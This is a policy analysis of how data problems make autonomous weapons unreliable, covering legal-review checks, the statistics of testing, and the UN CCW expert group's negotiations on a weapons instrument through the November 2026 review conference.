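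Reviewers should first check whether the training and testing environments closely match the places where the military means to use the weapon, to catch discrepancies between development data and data in use. For the drone, they would compare the test images with the valley and might notice that hardly any show farm vehicles. They could then give a specific warning, and a commander who ignored it could no longer plead ignorance. The check cannot catch later changes, such as a new enemy tactic, or differences that nobody thinks to compare.

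They should also make sure that these environments are free of harmful bias. This requires separate error rates for different people, objects and places. Developers can calculate the rates, but state officials have to judge which differences are harmful. Officials will miss a bias against any group that has no separate error rate. For example, if the drone misreads irrigation trucks everywhere, comparing regions would not reveal the problem.

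The remaining check is whether the people involved could reliably anticipate problems or respond to them. It applies to all the data issues, on the assumption that some errors will get past the other checks. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the simple example of a system that flags someone as armed. A person checks the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the system had authority to attack, the same misreading could lead to a mistaken attack.

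A person needs time and the means to look in order to catch the error. Schwarz and Renic cite press reporting on Project Maven, an American targeting program, in which an operator could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Bo quotes a source who spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected militants, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Both arrangements would pass a review that only recorded whether human approval was required. Reviewers would have to watch operators at work, preferably with errors planted in the data, and count how many errors the operators catch. Even then, operators who know they are being tested may be more careful than they would be in a war.

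### What 3,000 successful trials can show

Testing supplies much of the evidence for a review, but showing that failures are rare takes many trials. A drone that fails once in a thousand uses has only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without failure, and a worse drone has an even smaller chance. A drone that does complete them therefore has a failure rate below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n trials without failure is 3 divided by n, so showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without failure.

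The same rule shows why checks for bias are difficult. If the trials included only 30 irrigation trucks and the drone classified all of them correctly, its error rate on such trucks could still be almost 10 per cent.

All this holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone fails in 0.1 per cent of ordinary uses, but that a tenth of its missions take place in wet, low light, where it fails one time in five. Its overall failure rate is then

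0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%,

about twenty times the limit that the trials seemed to establish. More trials in dry daylight would tighten the estimate for dry daylight and reveal nothing about the rest. Trials may also be less independent than they appear, because 3,000 flights over one dry range in one month amount to very few tests of the weather. If engineers then change the software, the old record no longer describes quite the same weapon. And an enemy will look for the conditions in which the drone fails, which a random sample of conditions does not imitate.

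Spazian and colleagues cite "Known Unknowns" and UNIDIR's 2016 paper for the finding that existing tests are poorly suited to identifying vulnerabilities, rating their likelihood, measuring reliability, and ensuring that operators could respond. Better tests would reduce the problem but not remove it, because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure" (*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025).

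States have also not agreed on how reliable a weapon must be. Bo asks whether a weapon becomes inherently indiscriminate at an error rate of 50 per cent or only at 70 per cent, and finds no clear answer. She also quotes a 2024 essay in which Holland Michel returned to accountability, arguing that being right 99.9 per cent of the time is not good enough if a military cannot say how it applies the law in the remaining cases. Running 3,000 successful trials would support that same figure, so even a perfect test programme would leave his question unanswered.

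### The recommendations and later practice

In the UNIDIR press release, Robin Geiss, the institute's director at the time, praised "Known Unknowns" for its "wide range of concrete ideas for action". The guide credits the report with a narrower set of proposals, namely the three checks for legal reviews and a significant overhaul of testing. The guide also bases its call for the overhaul on the 2016 paper. Defence ministries and their test agencies would be mainly responsible for the overhaul, working with developers. It addresses every data issue that a trial can reproduce, but not those nobody anticipates. The guide does not explain what the new tests should look like, which is a serious omission because the value of the three checks depends on them.

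Technical safeguards can help, but Spazian and colleagues repeat a warning from UNIDIR's 2016 paper that some of them add risk. The main example is redundancy, duplicating a component so that one can cover for another. Suppose a drone attacks only if a camera and a heat sensor agree, and each is wrong about 1 per cent of trucks. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one truck in 10,000. But if the developers trained both on data from the same dry farmland, half of the trucks that fool the camera may also fool the heat sensor, and both will then be wrong about one truck in 200.

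The extra sensor also makes the system more complex, giving its parts more ways to interact badly. Operators who see two sensors agree may stop checking for themselves, an effect known as automation bias. The 2016 paper similarly left open how far being able to inspect a system's code would prevent hidden interactions in highly autonomous systems.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review more recent research on making systems detect "out-of-distribution" data, meaning data unlike those used in training. Typically, the program scores how much a new image differs from its training images, and if the score is above a set threshold, it stops or asks a person for help. With a low threshold, the drone will constantly interrupt its operator, but with a high one it will miss some unfamiliar scenes. The method might have caught the wet truck, but it would not catch enemy troops in civilian vans, because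 the vans look the same as before.

Afina's *Bytes and Battles*, a 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, looks at how civilian organisations govern data and what armed forces could learn from them. It also considers the consequences of data having both civilian and military uses. Civilian data governance usually includes records of where data came from, who labelled them and who may use them. Such records would give weapons reviewers much of what they need to compare training data with the environment where a weapon is meant to be used.

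This makes the approach a useful complement to "Known Unknowns". The report's checks take place when a state assesses a weapon, which may be too late to repair its training set cheaply. But good records cannot show whether the next battlefield will resemble the data. Civilian rules also work partly because regulators can inspect companies and people can complain, and military secrecy makes both harder. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

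UNIDIR (2026) lists data, governance across the full life cycle, and the technical basis of trustworthiness and accountability among the main themes of its work on military AI. Governing a system throughout its life fits the reasoning in "Known Unknowns" better than reviewing it once, because a weapon's surroundings keep changing after approval. Cummings draws on the experience of self-driving cars in San Francisco to propose a framework for analysing hazards in AI weapons, and recommends more partnerships for testing them. Road experience is a good source of failures to test for because it includes crashes that the designers had not expected.

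## August 2021 to November 2026: data in the Geneva talks

UNIDIR presented "Known Unknowns" at an hour-long online side event to the GGE on 10 August 2021, less than three months after publishing it. Holland Michel spoke alongside Maria Vanina Martinez, a computer scientist at the University of Buenos Aires. The programme covered which data issues make autonomous weapons fail, how to anticipate them, and what policymakers should do about them.

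The argument also reached delegates through the guide by Spazian and colleagues, which summarizes the findings of 15 UNIDIR studies under six topics from the GGE's discussions. Findings from "Known Unknowns" appear under four of them: definitions, weapon characteristics, accountability and legal reviews. A diplomat preparing for a debate on legal reviews could find Holland Michel's checks in the guide without reading his report.

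The event and the guide presented the argument to delegates, but they do not show that any government acted on it. Later GGE drafts contain clauses on biased data and realistic testing that look much like his recommendations, but the similarities could easily have come from other sources. The GGE had already discussed biased data sets in 2019, and UNIDIR's 2018 primer had warned about training data that do not match the place of use.

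### From "possible measures" to a draft text

The CCW's sixth review conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021. Campaigners wanted it to open treaty negotiations. Instead, the parties told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022) and gave it ten days of meetings for 2022. Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, complained that the mandate fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

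In November 2022 the parties asked the group to speed up this work (United Nations, 2023). A year later they gave it the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about which they wanted could still work on the same text.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it as delegations commented. Bias was one of the difficult subjects. The InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), a study funded by Stop Killer Robots, used transcripts of the 2024 sessions to map the disagreements and found deadlocks over how to apply the concepts of human control, bias and risk in practice.

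Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, took up the subject. In a 2024 report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026. He also encouraged the Assembly to work on the issue in parallel with existing talks, according to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*. The Assembly's resolution 79/62 provided for consultations, where in den Bosch gave a briefing on the GGE's mandate. He called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula" in his speech, which appears in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament.

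On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW parties to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The vote is good evidence of how many governments wanted negotiations, but it could not make the CCW parties start them.

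### What the draft contains on data

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 lists the wording the group had provisionally agreed on. The table compares this wording with the concerns in "Known Unknowns".

| Concern | December 2025 draft | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | States should prevent and mitigate unintended bias, including in data sets, "as much as possible" | Separate error rates for different people, objects and places |
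| Tests unlike the battlefield | States should test weapons, including with realistic simulations of their use | How close the match must be, and how reliable the weapon |
| Unpredictable failures | A ban on use if the effects of an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | A rule for failures that are certain to occur in some form nobody can specify |
| Changes after review | States should review modifications that significantly affect targeting or the weapon's effects | A new review when only the battlefield has changed |
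| Errors that people fail to catch | States should provide training and understandable interfaces, and counter automation bias | A test of how many errors operators actually catch |
| Incomplete, poor or false data | No specific provision | Checks for sensor faults, gaps and spoofing |

The draft's ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects comes closest to resolving the "known unknowns" paradox, but it leaves open whether a commander must be able to anticipate each specific mistake or only the likely harm in general.

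Some of the most useful clauses do not mention data. Under these clauses, states should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. They should also restrict the weapon to military objects within a defined perimeter. These limits partly meet the duty to limit use that the paradox seems to require.

The clause on modifications would cover a software update that significantly changed how a weapon selects targets. Under another clause, a system should not be able to significantly change its mission parameters, including by learning during use, without human intervention. But if an enemy starts moving troops in civilian vans, the data the weapon receives change even though the weapon itself does not. The testing section applies "as applicable" throughout a weapon's life, so a state could retest the weapon, but the draft doesn't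 specifically require this.

The draft also covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. It does not cover an unarmed reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports an area as free of civilians, even if soldiers attack because of that report. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that states may be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI, which could cover such a drone.

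### The arguments over testing and predictability

The GGE's last session under this mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Much of the debate on 2 September was about single words in the clauses on testing, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

Mexico and Australia wanted the text to call for "realistic" simulations, a word that the chair's latest wording had left out. Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain wanted to require them only "when necessary", since a state might be able to establish a weapon's performance in other ways. That condition is reasonable for a simple weapon with a long record, but it could let a state skip simulations for a complex one.

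A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security objected to removing another word, "variable", from the description of test environments. The speaker argued that without it, a state could test a weapon in a narrow range of conditions unlike those where it would be used. The two institutions proposed "representative and anticipated operational environments" instead. This wording addresses the same problem as Holland Michel's first check for legal reviews, although reviewers would still have to decide what counts as representative.

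Delegates also disagreed about whether weapons should be "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable". Several, including Australia and Singapore, wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia said a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and ensure compliance with IHL. Others had questioned whether these terms were part of IHL. The Utrecht speaker replied that predictability is an implicit requirement, since nobody can take precautions or judge proportionality without foreseeing the effects of an attack.

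Britain explained that traceability usually means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, but it suggested referring only to explainability. That would have removed the closest thing in the text to a requirement to keep records of training data. The Utrecht speaker proposed that states keep operational logs. These would help investigators after a mistaken strike, but would not show reviewers what data the developers had used to train the weapon.

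Ukraine wanted the wording on bias to say "must" instead of "should", because it regards reducing bias as part of the duty to take precautions. Peru preferred "to the extent feasible" to "as much as possible".

The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he told delegates that he had kept the paragraph with the disputed technical terms and explained in it what the terms required. He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. The United States wanted the text to state existing law accurately and not present other measures as law.

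According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the next day that it would join the consensus on the further understanding that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data sets. Companies and armed forces have reasons to keep these secret. But a state that buys a drone abroad needs to know what data the developers trained it on before it can compare those data with its own terrain.

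The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). 日本時事新聞 reports that the adopted elements call for measures against automation bias and against bias in data and AI models. Only the mention of AI models is new, since the December draft already covered data sets and automation bias.

The result on predictability was weaker. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text. That omission mattered more for the concerns in "Known Unknowns" than any of the changes to the wording on bias. Human Rights Watch agreed in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the group's report did not fully reflect its progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

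### Binding rules or existing law?

Support for negotiations had grown during the last year of the mandate. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria argued at a preparatory meeting for the review conference that more discussion without a negotiating mandate would not resolve the remaining disputes (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

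The ICRC also wants a treaty and set out elements for one in an August working paper (ICRC 2026). The treaty would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked states to turn the section on reviews, testing and bias into legal requirements. Other governments would then have grounds to complain if a state skipped the tests, though they would still have trouble finding out that it had.

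Russia said at the same preparatory meeting that IHL fully applies to weapons using AI and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans. In Russia's view, states should decide for themselves how humans control such weapons, and the weapons could reduce the humanitarian harm of war. Türkiye also opposes using the GGE's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

The United States argued against a treaty in a working paper that 日本時事新聞 summarises. It said states could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown new legal limits were necessary, and that autonomy used properly could reduce the danger to civilians.

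The point about revision is partly valid for data, because a treaty that prescribed particular tests would soon be out of date. But a treaty could require representative testing and leave the methods to technical guidance. Russia and the United States both claim that these weapons could spare civilians, and that claim is a reason to demand tests good enough to confirm it.

Armed forces might respond to a rule on bias by collecting more data, including data about civilians. Privacy International argued in 2026 that more data does not mean more accuracy. This is right if the new data only cover the same conditions as the old data. Data that fill the gaps can help, but collecting them may require the kind of surveillance that the group opposes.

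### The November 2026 review conference

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with several competing plans for the GGE. The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the group to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol within a year. Under a third proposal, the group would have negotiated a protocol by 2028.

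Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority backed the 2028 proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Treaty supporters gave up the word "protocol" during the last night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

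Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. both phrases had been removed, and the final wording was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Magnus Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from major arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The final document does not name the states that objected.

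The adopted document, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, requires the GGE to write the instrument itself, whereas the 2023 mandate required it only to formulate elements of one. The conference endorsed the September elements as the basis for this work, so the clauses on bias remain under consideration. The group will examine how existing IHL applies to these weapons, what would help states implement it, and whether the law needs further development. It could therefore bring back the ban on unpredictable weapons, if no state objects.

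The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, although it saw the overwhelming support for negotiations as a strong signal. Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the CCW. They could then adopt one without Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

The GGE will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the CCW parties in 2028. Its report must recommend whether they should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The group has to agree on that recommendation by consensus too.
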